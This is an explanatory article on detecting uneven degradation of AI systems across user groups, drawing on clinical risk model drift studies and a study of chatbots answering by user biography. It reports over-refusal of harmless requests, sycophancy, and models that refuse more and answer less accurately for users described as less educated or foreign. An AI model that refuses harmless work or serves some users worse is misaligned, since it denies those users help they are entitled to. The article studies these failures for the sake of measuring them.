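# Monitoring whether an AI system's behaviour degrades unevenly across user groups over time

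## What uneven degradation is and why small groups hide it

Uneven degradation is a fall in the quality of a deployed AI system that is larger for one group of users than for others. For example, a chatbot might start refusing harmless questions from people who write in Swahili, or giving worse code to customers of one product, while everybody else notices nothing. This can happen when developers replace models, retune safeguards or rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, or when the users and their questions change.

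Researchers who study clinical prediction models call uneven degradation "fairness drift". *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) defines it as performance drift that differs between subpopulations. Most older work on algorithmic fairness concerns people a system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. With a chatbot, the person at risk is usually the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls fairness towards the user "first-person fairness".

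The usual tools are poorly suited to detecting uneven degradation over time. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two open-source toolkits for measuring fairness, evaluate a model at a single moment, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Averages over all users are tracked continuously, but *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on clinical risk models, warns that fairness can worsen after deployment even when aggregate performance looks stable.

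### Level, gap, change and change in the gap

The symbol p(g,t) denotes the share of conversations from group g in period t that end in some bad outcome. Counting these outcomes requires a rule for deciding whether each conversation ended in one.

For helpfulness, the bad outcome is an answer that a grader judges too inaccurate or unclear to do what the user asked. A false refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless request. Anthropic calls this over-refusal in its June 2026 report on the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Honesty is harder to define, but in practice the bad outcome is an answer that presents an invented claim as fact (hallucination) or endorses a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy).

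These can move in opposite directions, so it matters which ones a monitor counts. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, it found markedly less hallucination and sycophancy but more false refusals on cybersecurity-related test cases in Claude Code, its programming tool. A security engineer and a casual user could have judged that release quite differently.

With the outcome fixed, four quantities follow, where h is a comparison group and s an earlier period:

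- the level, p(g,t)
- the gap, p(g,t) − p(h,t)
- the change, p(g,t) − p(g,s)
- the change in the gap, [p(g,t) − p(h,t)] − [p(g,s) − p(h,s)]

People mix these up constantly, and they call for different remedies. Here are some false-refusal rates that a monitor should tell apart:

| Situation | Group g, before → after | Everyone else, before → after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing gap | 8% → 8% | 4% → 4% | 0 points |
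| General decline | 4% → 8% | 4% → 8% | 0 points |
| Others improved | 4% → 4% | 4% → 2% | +2 points |
| Uneven degradation | 4% → 8% | 4% → 4% | +4 points |

Uneven degradation requires both a rise in p(g,t) and a widening gap between group g and other users. A monitor that tracks only the gap would raise an alarm when service improved for the other users, and one that tracks only the change in p(g,t) would not distinguish a general decline from a selective one.

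Changes in percentage points and changes in ratio can also lead to different conclusions. If one group's refusal rate goes from 2% to 4% and another's from 6% to 8%, the gap stays at four points, but refusals have doubled in the first group and risen by only a third in the second. An operator has to choose both the scale and the measure in advance. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica's journalists found racial disparities in its false positive rate, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated equally well across groups. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they used different definitions of fairness, both of them defensible.

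The overall rate depends on all four quantities and also on who is using the system. Davis and colleagues describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In February 2021 the median number of patients the hospital would have to screen to find one true case jumped from 19 to 136, largely because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original patients, the figure was 22. An overall figure can therefore change sharply with hardly any change inside the groups. Worse, it can stay steady while the system's performance for one group deteriorates badly.

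### Who belongs to which group

All of this assumes that the operator knows g, which it often does not. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists a lack of insight into users' characteristics among the gaps in current monitoring, and notes that gaining this insight is in tension with privacy.

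Asking users which group they belong to gives the cleanest labels for those who answer. But Tomar (2025) points out in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions running audits lack complete data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records contradict each other. Who declines may depend on the group, in which case those who answer are a skewed sample of all users.

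The language a user writes in is visible in every conversation. It works well for checking whether the system has got worse in Swahili. It fails as a stand-in for nationality or education when people write in a second language. For example, a Pakistani engineer who writes fluent English would be grouped with Americans.

Account data include the product, the subscription, the country and sometimes a name. The product is about as reliable a label as a monitor will get, though a monitor can learn nothing about the person from it. Names are less reliable. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT models, given only the names of 263 users of X, correctly guessed gender for 94%, race or ethnicity for 69%, age bracket for 35%, and all three for 23%. Analyses also tend to drop names that aren't on familiar lists. OpenAI's 2025 study of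 ChatGPT use, for example, excluded ambiguous or unlisted names as "unknown", according to Quartz. Eloundou and colleagues instead replayed the same request under different names, a method they acknowledge cannot capture differences in what groups ask about or how they write.

The remaining option is to infer users' demographics from the conversations themselves. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated their own demographics, and had a language model guess those demographics from the remaining messages. On a score where 1 is perfect, the model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its errors were uneven across groups, which these overall scores don't show. It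 labelled half the women as men, assigned roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users to the wrong country (often the US or Britain), and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket.

For a monitor, these errors are worse than random noise. Technical content was one of the cues that made the model more likely to label a user "male". Suppose an update makes a chatbot refuse more questions about network security. Women who ask such questions would tend to be labelled male, so the refusals they receive would be counted as men's. Random mislabelling only shrinks the measured gap between groups, but mislabelling that is correlated with the outcome can bias it in either direction. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, reports that using inferred race instead of self-reported race can shrink or inflate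 a measured disparity.

### One small group among twenty

Now suppose that membership is known perfectly. A chatbot has 20 user groups, one with 62% of the traffic and nineteen with 2% each. False refusals run at 4% everywhere. Then an update doubles the rate to 8% in one small group and leaves the others alone. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 8% = 4.08%.

At a million conversations a week, the affected group has 20,000 of them and now gets 1,600 false refusals instead of 800. The overall false refusal rate on a dashboard rises from 4.00% to 4.08%.

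The operator can only estimate that figure, because deciding whether a refusal was false takes careful checking, and people can check only a sample. Say they check 2,000 random conversations a week. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of conversations checked. For the whole sample, that is √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The rise of 0.08 points is less than a fifth of that.

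Looking at the group separately helps less than one would hope, because only about 40 of the 2,000 conversations come from it. The expected number of false refusals in the group rises from 1.6 before the update to 3.2 after. The standard error at the old rate is 3.1 points, nearly as large as the four-point rise. Even at the doubled rate, nearly 4% of weeks would show no false refusals.

An alarm has to go off at some count. For five or more refusals in 40, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a false alarm, meaning an alarm when nothing has changed. At a true rate of 4%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 refusals are 0.1954, 0.3256, 0.2646, 0.1396 and 0.0538. They add up to 0.9790, which leaves 2.1% for five or more. The same sum at 8% leaves 21%. That second number is the test's power, its chance of raising the alarm when the change is real. Moving the threshold trades one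 against the other:

| Alarm at | False-alarm chance per week | Chance of catching the doubling in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7.5% | 40% |
| 5 or more | 2.1% | 21% |
| 6 or more | 0.5% | 10% |

None of these is a good monitor. The remedy is more data, and the usual approximation shows how much. Take one planned test, one-sided because only a rise matters, with a 5% false-alarm chance and 80% power. Those choices correspond to the multipliers 1.645 and 0.84. If the old rate of 4% is known exactly, the number of conversations needed is

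n = [1.645 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² / 0.04² ≈ 190,

or nearly five weeks of checks. The old rate is rarely known exactly, though. Comparing two groups of equal size, one at 4% and one at 8%, takes about 435 conversations from each, because both rates now carry sampling error. At 40 a week that is eleven weeks. (Comparing the small group with the huge one is much cheaper, at about 200 from the small group, since the big group's rate is almost free of error.) The change in the gap between two small groups involves four estimated rates, and by the same approximation it needs roughly 730 conversations from each group in each period. So the quantity that best describes uneven degradation is also the most expensive to estimate.

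In practice, the required sample can easily be larger. Anthropic describes over-refusal in its newest models as very low in several areas, and changes in rarer events take more conversations to detect. Detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% against a known baseline takes about 2,000 conversations. Assigning conversations to the wrong group also increases the sample needed. If half the conversations assigned to the affected group come from unaffected users, the measured rate rises only to 6%, and the required sample grows from 190 conversations to about 680.

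Some monitoring systems handle numbers like these by dropping the small groups. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitor that by default requires 200 cases before it displays a group. In the example, that rule would hide all nineteen small groups, 38% of the traffic, in a typical week. In the paper's test on census income data, a stricter minimum of 500 removed the two smallest racial groups, with 311 and 271 people, and the largest reported difference in positive predictions fell from 0.330 to 0.288. The paper presents this as correct suppression of noisy groups, which is statistically defensible, but a reader who saw the smaller gap might well conclude that the model was fairer. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used data on more than 1.7 million operations and still had to limit its racial comparison to Black and White veterans.

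In large groups, by contrast, even changes too small to matter can be statistically significant. A year of weekly checks would cover about 64,000 conversations from the 62% group, enough to make a rise of 0.2 points significant, though hardly any users would notice it. Davis and colleagues (2022) raise this concern about hospitals, where a detector may flag drift too small to affect care. An operator therefore needs to set a tolerance in advance for how much change it will accept.

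### Many groups and many looks

The 2.1% chance of a false alarm is for a single test, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises as the test is repeated. If a monitor applies the five-in-40 rule every week for a year to one group in which nothing changes, that chance is 1 − 0.979⁵², or about 67%. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitor, repeats its tests in roughly this way. It recomputes its bias measures on each scheduled window of data and sends an alert when that window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

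Statisticians call this a multiplicity problem, in which many small chances of error add up to a large one. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees for a monitor. A pointwise guarantee means that the monitor's output at each step is correct with high probability. A uniform guarantee means that, with high probability, the output is correct at every step of the run. The weekly rule provides only a pointwise guarantee, but an operator who acts on any alarm at any time is relying on a uniform one.

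Monitoring many groups further increases the chance of a false alarm. If all nineteen small groups are unchanged and their samples are independent, at least one group triggers a false alarm in 33% of weeks, and there are about 21 false alarms a year. Monitoring many groups also makes the highest observed refusal rate nearly meaningless. If every group's true rate is 4%, there is a 77% chance each week that at least one small group shows four or more refusals in its 40 conversations, an apparent rate of 10% or higher.

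Tomar found the same problem in census data. When the audit was rerun with only the random seed changed, which also changed the rows sampled, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed in 58% of cases. These groups had a median of 161 people each, four times the size of the weekly samples here. An operator may therefore learn almost nothing about group 14 from a result such as "group 14 now fares worst", even if it is true of the sample.

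*KAISEN* reports the average time between false alarms for this sort of monitor and the average delay before it detects a real change. Under the five-in-40 rule, false alarms come 48 weeks apart on average in a single group, which seems acceptable, but only three weeks apart across nineteen groups. The rule takes an average of 4.7 weeks to catch the doubling. By then the eighteen unaffected small groups will have produced about two false alarms, and whoever investigates can't tell from the counts which alarm reflects a real change.

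The crude correction is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the tests. Nineteen groups over 52 weeks make 988 tests, so a 5% chance of any false alarm in the year leaves about 0.005% for each. The threshold then rises to nine refusals in 40. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also cuts the chance of catching the doubling in a given week from 21% to 0.4%, which makes the monitor practically useless.

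*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes detecting gradual decline in particular patient subgroups from limited data as an open challenge. Better methods start by combining information across groups and weeks. Shrinkage pulls each group's estimated rate towards the average of all groups, most strongly where there is little data, so four refusals in 40 conversations are no longer taken to mean a true rate of 10%. Sequential testing accumulates evidence from week to week and keeps the limit on false alarms valid however often the operator checks the results. Audit sampling changes which conversations people review, so a group with 2% of the traffic can supply far more than 2% of the sample.

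## Clinical risk models whose accuracy drifted apart between patient groups

A clinical risk model uses a hospital's data about a patient to estimate the chance of an event, such as death within 30 days of an operation. The hospital eventually learns whether the event happened, so researchers can check millions of predictions, years after development ended, without paying anyone to grade them.

Davis and colleagues' 2025 study of US veterans' hospitals covers 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then ran the models on each quarter's patients from 2014 to 2023. The predictions did not affect anyone's treatment, so no doctor could make a prediction look wrong by preventing the death it predicted. But the study replayed old data, and a live system might drift differently.

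Each model was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. The inputs were based on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons and included the procedure, the patient's illnesses and earlier use of care, but not race or ethnicity. The team turned risks into yes-or-no predictions by flagging every patient whose predicted risk exceeded 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission or 3.7% for pneumonia.

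The study's main results concern calibration and accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about five in every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 5% go on to have the event. The integrated calibration index is the average distance between predicted risks and observed rates, so zero means perfect calibration. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model's yes-or-no prediction was correct.

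When an outcome is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the patients who don't have it. At the start, the pneumonia model flagged 72% of the patients who went on to develop pneumonia (its sensitivity) and correctly left 81% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Roughly 2% developed it, so accuracy was 0.02 × 72% + 0.98 × 81%, or about 81%. If accuracy falls in one group, it's usually because the model has started flagging more patients who don't go on to develop pneumonia.

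### Detecting drift and repairing the models

The team kept two versions of each model. They left one as it was in 2013 and updated the other whenever its calibration worsened among patients as a whole.

The detector starts from a calibration curve, which links each predicted risk to the rate at which the event occurs. As outcomes arrive, the software adjusts the curve slightly towards the latest data so that it reflects current performance. Each prediction's error is the gap between the predicted risk and the event rate the curve gives for it. The Adwin (adaptive windowing) algorithm then searches the series of errors for a point after which they are clearly larger. When it finds one, it raises an alert and returns the window of recent patients, whose data are used for the update.

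A further test chooses the mildest repair that works. It can keep the model, shift all the risks up or down, stretch or compress them as well, or bend them along a curve. The middle two options have the form

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A shift changes only a, and a linear recalibration changes both a and b. Whichever repair the test selects, two patients with the same old risk get the same new risk, whatever their race or sex. If the model is wrong about only one group, correcting it for that group this way makes it wrong about the others.

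The death model needed two recalibrations, in 2014 and 2018. The pneumonia model needed four, in 2014, 2016 and twice in 2020. The readmission model needed six, two each in 2014 and 2020 and one each in 2017 and 2018. All three needed recalibration in 2014, the first year after their training data ended, and a third of the recalibrations came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Updating kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. It restored both calibration and accuracy for the readmission model but pushed sensitivity below its starting level.

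The detector monitored only the whole population, which is normal practice. *KAISEN* notes that little work has applied sequential change detection to fairness in clinical AI.

### What happened to the gaps

| Groups compared | Model | Accuracy gap without updates | What updating did to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients | Pneumonia | Widened | Left it open, though both groups improved |
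| Black and White patients | Readmission | Stable | Nothing much |
| Women and men | Death | Widened | Slowed the widening |
| Women and men | Readmission | Widened | Brought it back near its starting size |
| Women and men | Pneumonia | Widened | Nothing detectable |

The readmission model had the largest overall decline of the three, but it declined about equally for Black and White patients, so the gap between them hardly changed.

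The pneumonia model is the clearest case of uneven degradation. It became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell more steeply for Black patients. On the 2013 test cases, the model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap had to close before it could widen in White patients' favour. A monitor that recorded only the gap's absolute size would have shown fairness improving at first, even though accuracy was falling faster for Black patients than for White patients.

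The models began 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men. The gap then widened, most likely because accuracy fell further for men, who made up 91% of cases. An operator who had labelled women the disadvantaged group and watched only for harm to them would have missed the widening gap.

In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between men and women narrowed over the same years that their accuracy gap widened. Calibration stayed stable for women and deteriorated for men, so this fairness measure improved because the model got worse for men.

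Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, which kept the gap from narrowing. In later years, the gap was larger in the updated model than in the one that was not updated. The update would seem a mistake if judged by the gap alone, even though its main effect was to give men better predictions.

Davis and colleagues think this result probably reflects the sizes of the groups, with 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women. Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose that among patients with a predicted risk of 3%, the true rate has fallen to 2% for men and is still 3% for women. If 91% of these patients are men, the pooled rate is 0.91 × 2% + 0.09 × 3%, or 2.09%, and recalibration gives everyone that figure. The error for men drops from 1 point to 0.09, and the error for women rises from zero to 0.91. Averaged over all patients, the error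 falls from 0.91 points to 0.16, so the update looks like a clear success on any overall measure. (In the real data women did not fare this badly.)

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of the fairness measures in use, argues for a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of numerical equality. Under this standard, if a calibration gap closes because predictions for men get worse, the operator doesn't count that as an improvement and checks whether those predictions are still good enough. The review adds that groups which benefited less from the start might also be the first to see a decline.

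The general finding that gaps drift looks safe, but any single row of the table could be a fluke. The team fitted a straight line to each series of quarterly gaps and tested whether it sloped. They describe the study as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons, although they used a significance threshold of .01 instead of the usual .05. The paper tabulates nine measures of the gap. With three models, two pairs of groups and two versions of each model, that allows 108 trend tests. If nothing had drifted, about one would pass the threshold by chance, and several more than that passed. Agreement between accuracy and specificity adds very little evidence, because the two are almost equal for outcomes this rare.

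A straight line is also poor at detecting sudden changes. If a gap opened in early 2020 and closed a year later, the fitted slope might hardly change. The paper's discussion also says that updating reduced some of the widening in the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men, but the tests of that effect gave P values of .73 to .75, which are no evidence of an effect.

### Groups too small to follow

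The racial comparison left out Native American and Alaska Native patients. They had 11,396 operations in the evaluation period, or about 290 in each of its 39 quarters (the last quarter of 2023 was too recent for follow-up). If they died at the overall rate of 1%, there were roughly three deaths a quarter.

With three deaths in a quarter, measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A model that catches 82% of deaths on average, as this one did at the start, would catch all three in 55% of quarters and two of the three in another 37%. A quarterly chart would therefore jump mostly between 100% and 67% for ten years, even if the model's underlying sensitivity never changed. Pooling the whole period gives around 114 deaths, which is enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity but not of its trend. Shrinkage can make estimates for groups like this one more stable, but it doesn't add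 data about the group.

Even for women, who made up about 9% of cases, accuracy on rare outcomes was hard to measure. On the 2013 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity to deaths ran from 22.5 percentage points worse for women than for men to 21.5 points better. The national dataset had more than 170,000 operations in its first year, far more than most hospitals could collect.

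### When the patients change and the model does not

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell further for Black patients, but the calibration gap between Black and White patients was broadly stable, apart from a rise in 2023. This is puzzling because, if the model had become worse at estimating Black patients' risk, one would expect calibration to worsen too.

A change in the mix of cases could explain both. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose members differ in risk. The same thing can happen over time as the mix of patients within a group changes. In a hypothetical hospital, low-risk patients have a 2% chance of a complication and high-risk patients have a 20% chance. The model predicts each patient's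 risk exactly and flags anyone above 10%. At first 10% of a group's members are high-risk, and later 20% are.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group at high risk | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 82.4% |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Sensitivity | 52.6% | 71.4% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |

The model has not changed and still gives every patient the correct risk. But accuracy in this group falls by almost eight points and the false positive rate doubles, because the group now has more high-risk patients, most of whom never have the complication. If the mix of patients in the other groups stayed the same, monitoring would show a serious drop in accuracy for this group alone, along with higher sensitivity and unchanged calibration.

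Something like this may have happened to the pneumonia model. Patients in the veterans' study had more recorded illness after 2013. The share with kidney failure, for instance, rose from 11.5% in 2013 to 14.6% in the following decade. But the published figures don't establish whether recorded illness rose faster among Black patients, which is what matters here.

Pfohl and colleagues also explain why fairness measures conflict. Equal calibration across groups means that the outcome Y is independent of the group A given the predicted risk R, so once the predicted risk is known, group membership carries no further information about the outcome. Equal error rates require that R be independent of A given Y, so patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of predicted risks in every group.

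They examined six ways in which groups can differ. An optimal model that uses group membership is equally calibrated across groups in all six cases, but it is not guaranteed to have equal error rates in any of them. If an optimal model does not use group membership, equal calibration is guaranteed only when the same inputs imply the same risk in each group. Equal error rates are guaranteed for such a model only when the outcome is more common in one group but patients with the same outcome otherwise look alike across groups. An operator who requires both equal calibration and equal error rates is therefore usually setting a standard that even an excellent model could not meet.

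Their remedy is to compare like with like. To judge a group a, one takes the whole population, weights its members until their mix matches that of group a, and computes

T(a) = performance in group a − performance in the weighted population.

In the example above, weighting everyone else so that 20% are high-risk would lower their accuracy to 82.4% as well. T would be zero, and the mix would explain the whole gap. The same method works across time if this quarter's patients are weighted to match the mix of an earlier quarter.

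The team tested the method on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, but generally not when it was to predict whether a person has public health insurance.

Comparing matched patients can still excuse a bad model. A model that gives every patient the same risk, whatever their symptoms, is useless, but it passes this test perfectly if identical inputs imply identical true risk in every group, because it treats similar patients alike. The choice of what to match on also depends on beliefs about what causes the groups to differ, which the data alone may not support. Even a good explanation for the difference may not matter to the patients affected. If the group in the table gets twice as many unnecessary alerts as before,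 its members still have to deal with them.

The Care Assessment Needs score shows how much a change in outcomes can affect a risk model in use. It ranks more than five million US veterans by their chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days, and several of the health system's operations treat the top tenth as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of these high-risk patients who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores. Overall accuracy, calculated from the paper's published rates, was 89.87% in both years.

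Most of the fall in the share of correct flags follows from the drop in events. The cut-off flags a tenth of patients every year, but the share of all patients who were admitted or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. With fewer events to find and as many people flagged, more of the flags must be wrong. Even if the score had still caught the same 48.4% of events, the share of correct flags would have dropped to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also rebuilt the score without the inputs that had shifted most, and the drift was no smaller, which fits this explanation. These results are for the whole population, but the same arithmetic applies within a group. If admissions fall only among younger veterans, their flags will become less reliable relative to everyone else's, even if the model has not changed.

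### Holding the test cases fixed

Running every version of a model on the same cases separates changes in the model from changes in the patients more directly. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) did this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, with 496 people under 20 who have type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, defined as one with more than three episodes of very high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours.

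They divided each of four datasets into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies for updating a logistic regression: retraining on all past batches, retraining on the latest batch alone, retraining on a random subset of all past data about the size of one batch, and never retraining. They tested each version on the next batch and on a fixed set of 10% of patients held back from the start. The first test shows how the model would have performed for incoming patients, but a wider gap between groups might be due to the different children in each batch. The fixed set removes that possibility because every version is tested on the same patients.

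This table gives the average gap in sensitivity between the two halves of each comparison, in percentage points:

| Updating strategy | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random subset of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

According to the paper's text, retraining on the latest batch consistently amplified disparities, but its figures are more mixed. For age, education and income, this strategy had larger gaps than the two that drew on older data, but for sex it had the smallest gap of all. It did worse than never retraining only for age.

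The comparison with the random subset is the most informative part of the design. Both strategies train on about the same amount of data but differ in its variety, so a difference in their results cannot come from one having more data. A single batch may happen to contain few children from poorer households, and a model trained only on that batch will learn little about them. A random subset drawn from every earlier batch is less likely to have this gap.

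The samples are tiny, though. The smallest dataset has 99 patients, so its fixed test set holds about ten, or five of each sex if they split evenly. Bilionis and colleagues say such a test must be repeated with different random draws, which helps. But the table gives no margins of error, and a difference of two or three points between strategies means little.

A fixed test set also shows changes that average performance can hide. Up to 7% of predictions flipped from yes to no or from no to yes between successive rounds of retraining, and according to the paper, these flips may not show up in overall performance. They were somewhat more common in some groups. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, and for 4.2% of older patients, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. A parent who sees the warning appear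 and disappear may well stop trusting it, however well the model performs on average.

The researchers also had the model withhold predictions for cases that looked too different from its training data. This generally improved performance on the remaining predictions, but 8.4% of patients from lower-income households lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households. Evaluating only the remaining predictions would have missed this difference.

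Even with fixed cases, it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about an update. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied audits that run an updated model and its frozen original on the same fresh cases in each period. The quantity of interest is

D = average over periods of (|gap in updated model| − |gap in frozen model|),

and a negative value means that updating reduced the disparity. The absolute values cause trouble. If the true gap is zero, a sample will show some gap in one direction or the other, and once the sign is gone these errors can't cancel. Small samples therefore make small gaps look bigger than they are.

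In their example, the true gap between groups is zero for the frozen model and 5 points for the updated model. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, sampling error inflates the frozen model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated model's by only 0.04. The average estimate of the increase is therefore 3.05 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces the spread of the estimates but does not remove this bias. The same inflation must affect the diabetes figures above, where the groups are far smaller.

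The choice of statistical method can change an audit's verdict even when the data are the same. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits with 1,250 cases per period, Ceross and Zhu used two standard methods to calculate 95% intervals for D from identical data. Intervals from the first method contained the true value 92% of the time and gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones, leaving the rest undecided. Intervals from the second contained it 85% of the time and gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones. In 13 of those 43, the audit found a reduction in disparity that had not occurred. An organisation that wants a favourable result for its update could therefore get one by switching methods. Ceross and Zhu recommend reporting each group's own change alongside the gap, because the gap can also shrink when the better-served group gets worse.

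### What carries over to chatbots

The finding that applies most directly to chatbots is that an update can improve average performance but help some groups more than others, without anyone intending it. This happened in the hospital data because the team tuned the models on all patients together, and one group supplied most of the data. Chatbot developers are in the same position when they tune a model on pooled feedback that comes mostly from their largest user groups.

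Changes in case mix also affect chatbots. Some chatbots use a separate classifier that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a cut-off. The pneumonia model works the same way, with its false positives corresponding to harmless requests that the classifier blocks. If users in one country start asking more about network security, their false refusals will rise even though nobody has changed the classifier. As with the abstaining diabetes model, a chatbot that refuses more often can look better on the answers it still gives, so a monitor has to track both refusals and answer quality for each group.

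Chatbot developers have the advantage of being able to send the same prompts to the old and new models and compare the answers in pairs, as often as they like and before any user sees the new version. This comparison will miss changes in what people ask, so they still need to check live conversations.

The drift detector in the veterans' study works because every prediction can be checked against the actual outcome within 30 days, but a chatbot's operator seldom learns whether medical advice was right or whether a refusal stopped someone from finishing their work. Some answers can be checked automatically, such as code that passes or fails its tests, but for most conversations someone has to judge the answer. Those judgements cost money and may be less reliable for some groups. The veterans' hospitals also held self-reported race and sex for their patients, which chatbot operators rarely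 have for their users.

Clinical risk models can also be repaired by recalibration, which adjusts one number per patient, and the team could choose from a short list of corrections. Free text has no such number to adjust, so a developer who finds that a model's answers in Swahili have got worse may have to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, which could cause new side effects for other users.

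Developers can partly make up for the missing outcomes by asking a chatbot questions whose answers they already know and changing only what they tell it about the person asking.

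## Chatbots that answered differently according to the user's biography

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether chatbots give the same answer to a science question whoever asks it. They placed a short biography of the user before each question and varied only the biography. They first posted the paper in 2024, and the three models they tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B) date from that year. The models' developers have long since replaced all three.

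The team used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies. One describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, speaks poor English and likes fishing and old cars. Another describes Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD.

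A response counted as correct if the model chose the right option, incorrect if it chose another, and a refusal if it chose none. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a mistake does. But the two affect users differently, because users may believe a wrong answer but can look elsewhere after a refusal. A monitor should therefore record all three outcomes.

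In the main experiment, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education or poor English, and accuracy fell most when it described both. A second experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and similar wording. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and questions | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
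|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy on science questions fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by only 4 for the less educated American user. GPT-4 stayed within two points of its baseline throughout, but with a different set of biographies, its SciQ accuracy fell by two to three points for less educated users from the US, Iran and China.

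Llama's results show that "no biography" is a poor baseline. Every biography lowered its SciQ score by at least 11 points, and the score was lower for the more educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, every biography raised its score. Most of the change in Llama's answers apparently came from the presence of any biography at all. Comparing two biographies that differ in only one trait removes that effect.

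### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when given no biography. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from more educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised the rate much. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of questions from less educated foreigners and Llama refused 1.83%, both slightly below their rates with no biography.

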